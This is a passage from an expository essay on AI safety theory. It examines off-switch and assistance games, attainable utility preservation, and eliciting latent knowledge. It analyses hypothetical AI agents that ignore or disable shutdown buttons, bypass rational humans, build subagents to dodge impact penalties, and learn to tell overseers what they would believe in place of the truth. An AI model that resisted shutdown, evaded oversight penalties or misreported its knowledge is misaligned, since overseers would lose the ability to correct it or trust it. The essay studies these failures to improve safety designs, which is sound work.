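Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions respond to U. The second is what it would expect to lose if the human overruled it that often at random. The robot therefore does better to wait if it is uncertain enough and the human is discerning enough. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child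 an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers who exaggerate the robot's uncertainty strengthen its incentive to wait but make it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

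The same four researchers described the general setting in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). A human and a robot act over many steps and share a reward function, but only the human knows the parameter that determines it. Researchers now usually call such settings *assistance games*. The early ones had perhaps ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants in a Minecraft environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

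The guarantee is that a robot has no incentive to disable its off switch if it shares the human's goal, is uncertain what that goal is, and is dealing with a rational human. Nobody disputes the inequality behind this guarantee, but critics question how relevant it is to the situations in which people would want to use an off switch.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the robot's code contains a sign error, which makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, or 2 or 54 depending on θ.

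The faulty robot can learn θ from the human, but this won't change its action, because it rates the risky action as better in both cases. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises and loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can earn at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so the human would do better without the robot.

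Carey then added a shutdown button, which the faulty robot ignores. By its own calculation, carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth nothing. It also assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order, so it has a ready explanation for this one. He tried several fixes:

- **Force the robot to obey the button.** The human can then earn 0.9 per game on average by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that ignores the advice. If there is a route on which the button is unavailable, however, the faulty robot takes that route.
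- **Reward the robot for shutting down.** If the reward is large, a robot without the error also shuts down, and nobody gets any work out of it.
- **Compensate the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down.** This makes its behaviour depend on trifles. It stays within reach of the button if avoiding it would cost slightly more, but avoids it if there is a small saving, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

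Carey also criticised an earlier proposal in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. But suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. It will predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

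None of this contradicts the theorem. A robot has a positive incentive to wait if it thinks that U might be negative. The faulty robot is certain that it isn't, so it violates a condition of the guarantee, as the hollow cube did once Lakatos's teacher had restricted Euler's formula to simple polyhedra. But people want an off switch for cases where something else has failed, and this one works only if the designers got the reward function and the robot's prior beliefs right. Narrowing the guarantee to correctly programmed robots makes it true but much less useful. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the code was wrong. He was not rejecting assistance games, since he thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

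### A human who knows less than the robot

In the next counterexample, the robot has the right goal and the human makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, changes only what each player can see.

A human wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code for the job. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows the version but not the type of code, and the assistant knows the type of code but not the version. Running the code has these payoffs:

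| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code just deletes nothing on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 says no because the average payoff from running the code is −1, and a human with version 2.0 says yes because it is +2. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

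Suppose the assistant has legacy code. If it asks, the human will refuse in the case worth +3 and agree in the case worth −1, so asking is worth −0.5. Running the code without asking is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the assistant should do that. With modern code, asking is worth 2.5 and running it without asking is worth 0, so the assistant should ask. This combination earns 7/4 on average, and Garber and colleagues report that it is the only optimal way to play. The assistant wants exactly what the human wants and is uncertain what will be best, yet it bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

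In the original proof, the value of waiting is max(U, 0), which requires a human who can see U. The human in the file game sees only part of what determines U and has to decide based on an average. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. The 2016 game met this condition because the only unknown was the human's own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that the human might know some key fact that the robot lacks. In the file game, the assistant also knows something that the human lacks.

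Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasised three conditions, which were a shared goal, an uncertain robot and a rational human. Judged against those conditions, this counterexample is only global, like Abel's series, and it exposes a hidden premise, that the human knows U. Someone who reads the formal definition strictly could reply that it already states this premise. But the premise is easy to overlook in the informal claim that uncertain robots will let rational people switch them off.

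Adding the premise repairs the guarantee, but the guarantee then no longer covers the systems people worry about most, which may have better sensors and think faster than their users. A designer could instead have the assistant tell the human everything it has observed. In the file game, the code would then run only in the two cases where it works, giving an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always ask first.

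Giving the human some of the missing information, or letting the assistant say slightly more, can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with two types of code and three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When the human knows the full number, they agree on 1.1 and 2.0 but refuse on 1.0, where one type of code does serious damage. They would also refuse the other type on 1.0, although it works there, so the assistant does better to run that type without asking. In another of their examples, adding a single message to those the assistant can send changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

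The assistant avoids shutdown only when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be worrying, because the assistant bypasses people to maximise a payoff function that may not capture everything they care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside examples built to show them.

### The value of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their proof to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines two of that theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent maximises expected utility. People often give extra weight to the worst case instead, and developers may want AI systems to do the same, but such an agent can have reason to refuse free information because it might be misleading. The second is that the agent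 is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, so real systems will have to approximate. According to Neth, if an agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, there will be some situation in which it should turn down free information.

Even an agent that satisfies Good's assumptions can misunderstand the answer. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, a robot assistant, is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking becomes the worse option if Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, or if asking takes up more than half a point's worth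 of Alice's time. The incentive to ask is always positive in the original game, but it becomes small as the robot grows confident, and a small chance of error or a small loss of time can then outweigh it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch, but does not claim that uncertainty is sufficient. The guarantee also assumes optimal play, which may not be achievable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn, over many rounds, to earn close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Garber and colleagues caution that their results, too, may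 not describe systems that fail to find optimal strategies.

### Fully updated deference

Neth's robot may decide that the human's answer isn't worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised nearly the opposite objection, that a capable AI system will value the information so highly that it finds a way to get it without letting anyone switch the system off.

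Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third, which it considers equally likely. Suppose the AI could score 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and a compromise would score 4 either way. Suppose also that the programmers know which goal is right and would score 6 by themselves. Guessing then has an expected score of 5, the compromise scores 4 and shutting down scores 6, so the AI should let them press the button.

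But the AI can also prevent the shutdown, study the programmers until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a score of 10. Once it has learned everything that people can teach it, it has no further reason to defer to them. It can resist even before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will learn.

The same problem arises with the robot that expected 7 from acting and 9 from asking a perfect judge. If it can disable its switch and then learn U another way, it also gets the larger of U and 0, which is worth 9. This ties with asking a perfect human. Asking a human who is right 95% of the time is worth 8.45, so a robot that can learn U without losing any value should disable the switch, although asking is still better than acting without knowing U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that their model makes the human the only source of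 information, and that with other sources a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition of the result, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

One way to avoid the problem would be to convince the AI that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. Arbital argues that this would remove the AI's reason to hand over control. The AI accepts shutdown because it expects people to pursue the right goal afterwards. That expectation makes sense only if people's behaviour depends on what the right goal is, in which case the AI can learn about the goal by watching them.

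Some uncertainty may remain when the AI has learned all it can. Arbital points out that the AI will then pursue the probability-weighted average of the remaining possibilities, as if that average were a fixed goal. People may never need the switch if this goal is close to what they want. Otherwise, the AI has the usual reasons to resist shutdown and to stop anyone from changing the rule by which it learned the goal.

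### Deference as such, or deference while it is useful

Russell replied in an exchange quoted in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley. He thought the objection misunderstood the proposal, because an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. An AI that started with few assumptions would gradually converge on what people want, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. If it ended up with a goal so close to the right one that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than they could by themselves. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the AI would ask before doing it unless it already knew what the human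 would decide, and that if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth collecting, and that it may still be far from certain then. He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to leave the AI with a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI wouldn't let them change the rule. Programmers who left out a line of code would therefore be unable to add it later.

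Carey's sign error is a reason to doubt Russell's first reply. The programmers in that example made an ordinary mistake that left the robot unable to represent the truth, though they never decided to rule it out. Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't settle much either, because he defines the small error by the benefit people still receive. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a real learning rule would come that close.

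*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case in which a robot can't be sure of a human's goal after watching the human act. Suppose that one goal makes a single action best, and that a second goal makes the same action and one other equally good. A perfectly rational human would always take the shared action under the first goal, but only half the time under the second. A robot that initially considers both goals equally likely should therefore give the first a probability of 2/3 after seeing the shared action. The human is already perfectly rational, so greater rationality can't raise this. The paper proposes that the human choose actions partly to teach the robot, and that the robot interpret them that way. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that passive observation can leave a robot uncertain, but the remedy suggests that people and robots can do better by cooperating,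 as Russell's approach intends.

The blog post concludes that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. They also seem to be defending different guarantees. Carey noted that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had claimed both that their approach gives the robot an incentive towards corrigibility and that it does so insofar as redirecting the robot is valuable.

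On the weaker reading, the robot lets people switch it off as long as it can learn something useful from their decision. A fully updated AI that ignores the switch does not violate this guarantee, since it has nothing left to learn. This qualification was part of the original claim, so Russell isn't redefining terms to escape a counterexample. On the stronger reading, the robot lets people switch it off whatever it believes. Fully updated deference is a global counterexample to that guarantee. A better argument about the value of information can't repair the guarantee, because that value falls to zero once the robot has nothing more to learn.

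The difference between the two guarantees hardly matters if the AI's model of human values is accurate. If the model is wrong, the AI will also misjudge when deference is useful, and people will need the switch just when the weaker guarantee no longer requires the AI to respect it. So Russell's reply is adequate for someone who trusts the learning process, but it doesn't help someone who wants an off switch in case that process goes wrong.

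Some researchers have therefore tried to secure the stronger guarantee by other means. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the AI several goals in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh a higher-ranked safety goal. He uses a version of Garber and colleagues' game in which the AI also sends messages, so that he can define truthfulness, and he penalises any first move that permanently removes later options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this framework does not need the AI to be uncertain about human preferences. It makes deference itself a goal, whereas the original argument derived deference from a wish to help. Carey's objection still applies, since a sign error in the highest-ranked goal could give the AI a reason to resist shutdown that no lower-ranked goal could outweigh. Other researchers have looked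 for agents that do not care when people shut them down, although theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley show how hard it is to design one.

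## Attainable utility preservation: a refuted formula and a defended idea

An off switch can't undo damage that an AI system has already done. If a factory robot with a badly specified goal wrecks an expensive machine, its designers can switch the robot off and correct its goal, but that won't repair the machine. Some researchers have therefore tried to make AI systems cautious from the start by subtracting from their reward a penalty for changing the world too much. They call a formula for this penalty an *impact measure*. Impact measures are attractive because designers wouldn't have to list everything the system should leave alone.

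An impact measure compares the world after an action with a baseline, and the choice of baseline strongly affects how a robot behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop the hands of a clock. If the baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the rubbish may collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

Designers must also decide which differences count. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalized the agent for states that become harder to reach than in the baseline. They scored how easily an agent can reach a state as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a number just below 1. After the agent smashes a vase, for example, every state with an intact vase scores 0.

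### Penalising changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a related measure, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. The agent isn't meant to pursue them, but it is penalized when an action changes how well it could pursue them. The set need not include the goal the designers actually wanted. Turner and colleagues expected the agent's abilities to achieve different goals to increase or decrease together, so an agent that stays able to achieve many goals probably stays able to achieve the right one.

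Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then devotes itself to that goal, with later rewards discounted. This is its *attainable utility* for that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the main goal and λ sets how much the penalty matters. The division makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

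Suppose a robot stands in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a crate directly below it. Its task is to reach the middle of the bottom row, which it can do in three moves whether it goes right or down first. Going down first pushes the crate into the bottom left corner, and the robot can never get behind it to push it out. The two auxiliary goals are to stand in the bottom left corner and to stand in the top right corner. Each is worth 1 on arrival, less 10% for every step taken.

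| First step | Value of bottom left | Value of top right | Penalty after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.11 |
| Go down | 0 | 0.656 | 0.50 |

If the robot waits, it needs five steps in total to reach the bottom left and three to reach the top right, which gives values of 0.9⁵ and 0.9³ for the two goals. Going right brings both goals nearer, which AUP penalizes slightly. Going down makes one of them impossible, which AUP penalizes more. Each later move adds a penalty of about 0.1 on either route, so the robot goes right, even though nobody told it that crates matter.

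AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides from its operators can do more than one that lets them switch it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding. Turner and colleagues also chose a *stepwise* baseline, in which the agent compares each action with doing nothing in its current state. This removes the incentive to throw away the rescued vase.

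### The 2019 experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny gridworlds. The agent could earn 1 point for its task, and the researchers secretly deducted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions. Training took 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each.

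An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests when its baseline was the agent never acting. AUP passed all five tests when the agent could plan nine steps ahead. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the claim that abilities rise and fall together. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said that in later work a single random goal had been enough in much larger environments. He added that the penalised agent sometimes did better at its task there than an agent with no penalty.

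A simpler version of AUP, without planning, disabled its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, and that operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty for disabling it now is 1, even though staying on indefinitely is worth 250 with the experiments' γ of 0.996. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing the two situations after several more steps of doing nothing, by which time the agent that left the switch alone has been shut down.

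The theorems in the paper establish only that the learning procedure converges. Turner's case for using AUP with much more capable systems was informal:

1. AI systems with flawed goals tend to cause catastrophes by gaining power.
2. An agent that gains power becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.
3. An agent that incurs only a small penalty has therefore gained little power.
4. With a large enough λ, the agent will choose a modest plan over a catastrophic one.

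### Building a second robot

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, argued from 2018 on that an agent could avoid the penalty by building another agent. He gave a particularly clear example in the *Appendix* to his series *Subagents and impact measures*.

A robot gets a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this is worth 100, with a discount of 10% per step. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. One move closer would raise this to 81, and one move away would lower it to 65.6. The penalty for either change is far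 larger than the reward for the blue button, so the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square, which is so far the intended effect of the penalty.

Now suppose that parts for a second robot are lying nearby.

1. The first robot assembles the second without moving from its square. Assembly takes time, but so does doing nothing, so its attainable utility is the same either way and the penalty is zero.
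2. It programs the second robot to wait two turns and then pursue the blue button by any means. Switching it on costs nothing, since the first robot could still walk to the glowing square as quickly as before.
3. The first robot does nothing from then on. The penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero.
4. The second robot walks to the glowing square, learns to teleport and presses the blue button.

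Armstrong calculated that this pays as long as walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

The third step of Turner's argument is false here. The penalty is zero throughout, yet the world now contains an unrestrained robot that can teleport. AUP measures only what the first robot could do, as a stand-in for what people can do. Turner defended that choice on the podcast by saying nobody knows how to specify everything a human can do, whereas designers know which actions their robot can take. But a second robot can take over everything people care about without changing the first robot's abilities.

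Adding the second robot's abilities to the formula would require defining what counts as a second robot. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong points out that the first robot could set a boulder rolling instead. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning aside, and a fixed program does the same to a robot, so it is hard to say why only the robot has "abilities".

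The guarantee fails along with the step, at least in Armstrong's gridworlds, so the subagent is both a local and a global counterexample to AUP with this formula. It is less certain that a real system could do the same. In 2018 Turner replied that building a powerful new machine would make an agent either better or worse at other goals, and that AUP penalises both. He had also proposed *intent verification*, which would penalise any action that didn't make the agent better at its own main goal, since such actions might be attempts to get round the measure.

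Armstrong answered that the agent would design the machine to cancel its own effect on the penalty. He didn't prove that this is always possible, but argued that if a human can find such designs in toy worlds, a much more intelligent agent could probably find them elsewhere. He added that the design only has to reduce the penalty, because almost any useful plan incurs some. The burden of proof is on those offering a guarantee, who need to rule this case out.

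### Other baselines and relative reachability

The first robot escapes the penalty so easily because the stepwise baseline resets every turn. Armstrong found that the second robot has less freedom if the baseline is a world in which the first robot never acted. The first robot can then incur a penalty even while standing still, if its abilities differ from what they would have been in that world.

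He illustrated this with a robot that starts eight moves from a red button, which it can reach on foot this time. It again wants to press a blue button. If the designers penalise only gains in its ability to reach the red button, it must stay at least eight moves away from it and take a winding route of 28 turns. A second robot can take the direct route past the red button in 9 turns, because its position doesn't change how quickly the first robot could get there. But the second robot must not step on the red button or be ready to do so on command. The penalty was supposed to limit the robots' abilities, but it now limits only the second robot's actions.

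If losses count too, the second robot has to keep the first one's attainable utility exactly at the baseline. If the second robot has taken the only pair of legs, it could stay near enough to the red button to reach it on command, but make sure that getting there always takes eight turns. Armstrong thought such arrangements were feasible and concluded that subagents would mostly neutralise AUP even with this baseline.

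Relative reachability fares no better than AUP with a stepwise baseline, since the first robot can again avoid any penalty by doing nothing. With the baseline in which the first robot never acts, Armstrong judged that subagents don't defeat it. Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, and a robot that gives its only legs to an independent machine loses options and is penalised. But the measure withstands subagents partly because it never restrained an agent from gaining power.

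Changing the baseline therefore doesn't repair AUP. The baseline in which the agent never acts is also the one that made agents put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a further problem with the stepwise baseline when he spoke to Turner. Suppose a robot opens a door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so AUP penalizes the robot for saving it. Turner replied that he didn't know how to keep the benefits of the stepwise baseline without this result.

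### Making the main goal the auxiliary goal

Turner posted a revised formula three days after Armstrong's illustrated post. He had noticed a similar loophole. If the auxiliary goal is survival, an agent could build a machine that watches the agent and limits its lifespan whenever it tries to maximise survival. The agent could then become powerful in every other way without changing its measured ability to survive.

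His main repair was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal. An agent gains power because power helps with that goal, he argued, and it can't become more able to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue that same goal. Write V(s) for the most reward the agent can expect on its main goal from state s onwards. The new penalty is

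λ · max(E[V after a] − E[V after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

The top line counts only gains in future ability, so the agent can collect immediate reward without being penalized. The bottom line measures what the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step. In the off-switch gridworld, the new version disabled the switch only for λ up to 0.125, whereas the earlier version without planning had done so for any λ up to 1.

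Armstrong's reply shows how to build the second robot without triggering this penalty either. Suppose construction takes ten turns. If the first robot finishes on time, it programs the second to hold it back for one turn before pursuing the goal. If it pauses for a turn and finishes late, it leaves out the delay. Either way, the second robot starts pursuing the goal after eleven turns. At each turn, building and doing nothing lead to the same expected reward, so the difference in the formula is zero. Once the second robot exists, the first does nothing.

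Armstrong said the second robot is only a vivid case of a more general problem. These formulas measure what an agent could do later if it chose, so an agent can lower its score by restricting its own later choices. In his gridworld with the walkable red button, a robot that could disable its own ability to turn could walk straight past the button. Turner said he basically agreed, and wondered whether some other design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself.

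### What Turner defended

Turner continued to defend the idea behind AUP, that an agent should do its task without gaining power. He thought this idea solved impact measurement in concept, but that he had not yet found a formula that fully captured it. When he finished his series of posts in 2020, he put a 70% probability on the claim that flawed goals tend to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking and, if that is true, 85% on the claim that the idea prevents catastrophe. He put only 25% on the claim that there is a simple formula that avoids catastrophe.

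Turner had separated the idea from his formula when he first proposed AUP in 2018, before Armstrong's objections. That makes his defence less like Delta's habit of redefining "polyhedron" whenever someone produced an awkward solid. He also accepted that the formula had failed to measure power and tried to write a better one, rather than redefining power so that the teleporting robot no longer counted.

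The idea itself would fail if an agent could cause a catastrophe with only the abilities it already has, for example because its main task is disastrous. It would be of little use if the tasks people most want done require a lot of power. Turner accepted that AUP would probably stop an agent from preventing the rise of other, dangerous AI systems.

But loopholes like Armstrong's can't count against the idea. Whenever an agent becomes powerful despite a small penalty, a defender can say that the formula mismeasured its power, and will be right by definition. The idea is protected only because it specifies what a good penalty would achieve without specifying how to calculate one. Engineers can't train an agent on the idea without a formula, and they need a guarantee about that formula. In 2018 Turner presented AUP as a closed-form solution to low impact, and that stronger claim was refuted.

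Turner was still optimistic in 2020, because critics had announced fatal problems before and most had turned out to come from design choices. He would have been surprised if this one were different. He acknowledged that the problem had survived every other improvement and that this was evidence it was harder, but he did not think the evidence was strong. It seems stronger than he allowed, because his changes to the goals, the scaling and the treatment of losses all kept the feature that Armstrong exploited, which is that the formula measures what an agent could do if it chose.

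### Later assessments

By 2021 Turner was less excited about using impact measures to control very capable systems, though not mainly because of subagents. He told Filan that even a perfect measure would still let developers choose how much impact to allow, and that competition would push some of them to allow too much. He also said impact measures don't address *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers specify. And he had come to doubt that maximising any objective was a good way to describe the AI systems people should want. He reprinted the AUP paper in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but later added a notice to his older posts saying that they had wrongly treated reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

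In an earlier episode of AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people want. She cited Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which judging the side effects requires knowing something about people's preferences. Turner's experiments with random goals don't settle the question, because he and his colleagues chose side effects that interfere with many different goals.

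*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes up AUP with a more modest aim. It replaces attainable utilities with scoring functions of any kind, and adjusts λ while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance. The paper uses *conformal* methods, statistical techniques for controlling error rates, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run. This guarantee suits a system whose mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to recover from, and is less suited to Armstrong's robot, which has to build its successor only once.

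## Eliciting latent knowledge: many repairs, one recurring failure

Armstrong found loopholes in formulas that Turner had written, whereas researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) try to defeat schemes they proposed themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines nine ways of training an AI system to tell people what it knows and, for each one, describes a case in which it could fail. Under all nine, the system can do well in training by telling people what they would have believed anyway.

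### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, often combining actions in ways the vault's owners can't follow. It relies on a *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to rate videos as they do. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video this second model rates highest.

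A video can get an excellent rating even if the diamond it shows isn't there. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want people to depend on staying ahead of their own security system.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have used information about the screen in its calculations. This information is its latent knowledge, which affects the video but isn't visible in it. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

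The simplest method is to ask about situations in which people are sure of the answer, reward the reporter for agreeing with them, and hope that it stays truthful when they aren't sure. But two very different reporters would get full marks:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

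| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | It's gone | It's there | It's there |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, where people would mark the wrong answer as right. If the training data includes a few such cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled them.

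To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and its owners both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The owners might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator has to search those points for the diamond and convert the result into a value of the owners' variable. The simulator just runs the owners' network on the video. Christiano and colleagues accept that no real model would be so tidy, but they see no reason why a messier one would be easier to train to be honest.

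### Any consistent case counts

ARC wants a method that works however training shapes the predictor. The method must guarantee that the reporter never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, and that this honesty adds little to the compute needed to train and run the predictor. Any logically consistent and physically possible situation can therefore serve as a counterexample, however unlikely.

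One reason for such a strict rule is that a method that depends on people outwitting an AI system may stop working soon after AI systems overtake them, perhaps with little warning. The other is that thinking of one bad case on paper is much quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice.

The rule also restricts what counts as a failure. The Breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. If a model predicts exactly how a fake diamond will look on camera but says the real one hasn't moved, we can tell that something is wrong without a theory of knowledge. A Builder therefore has little chance to escape a counterexample by redefining "know" or "honest", the way Delta kept redefining "polyhedron".

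The worst-case rule affects how Lakatos's distinction applies. The Breaker has shown only that nothing in the training favours the translator, not that the simplest method *will* produce a human simulator. If ARC wanted a method that usually works, this would be only a local counterexample. But ARC wants a guarantee for every consistent case, and a single case where training could produce the simulator refutes that. The counterexamples in the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) report are therefore both local and global, though many would be only local if ARC wanted a weaker guarantee.

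### Better training data

The first repair takes the labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera, and the operator uses number 9. A viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 won't notice the hack. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gets answers wrong in training, so the translator scores better.

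A better simulator can get round this by simulating a viewer who checks for all hundred hacks. It then gives the right answer whenever the operator uses a trick people could have thought of. But the vault's AI may later use a trick that depends on physics nobody has learned, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory. The simulated viewer sees nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

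So the next proposal tries to extend what people can understand by having AI assistants, trained by something like debate, do research and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. But it may cost far less to train a neural network to predict how proteins fold than to train a system to explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of vaults, the money will run out before people understand everything the predictor has learned, and the reporter can simulate the best-informed person the budget allows. The assistants might eventually succeed with an unlimited budget, so this counterexample depends on ARC's requirement that honesty be cheap.

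*Imitative generalisation* is meant to avoid the research. A computer searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most help them predict the videos, and people adopt it. But the best model for predicting videos may not contain diamonds or robbers. People would then have a model that predicts every pixel, but would still need to work out what it implies about the diamond.

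### Penalising the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough. They turned to penalties on how the reporter works and looked for one that would be larger for the simulator than for the translator, even when both gave the same answers.

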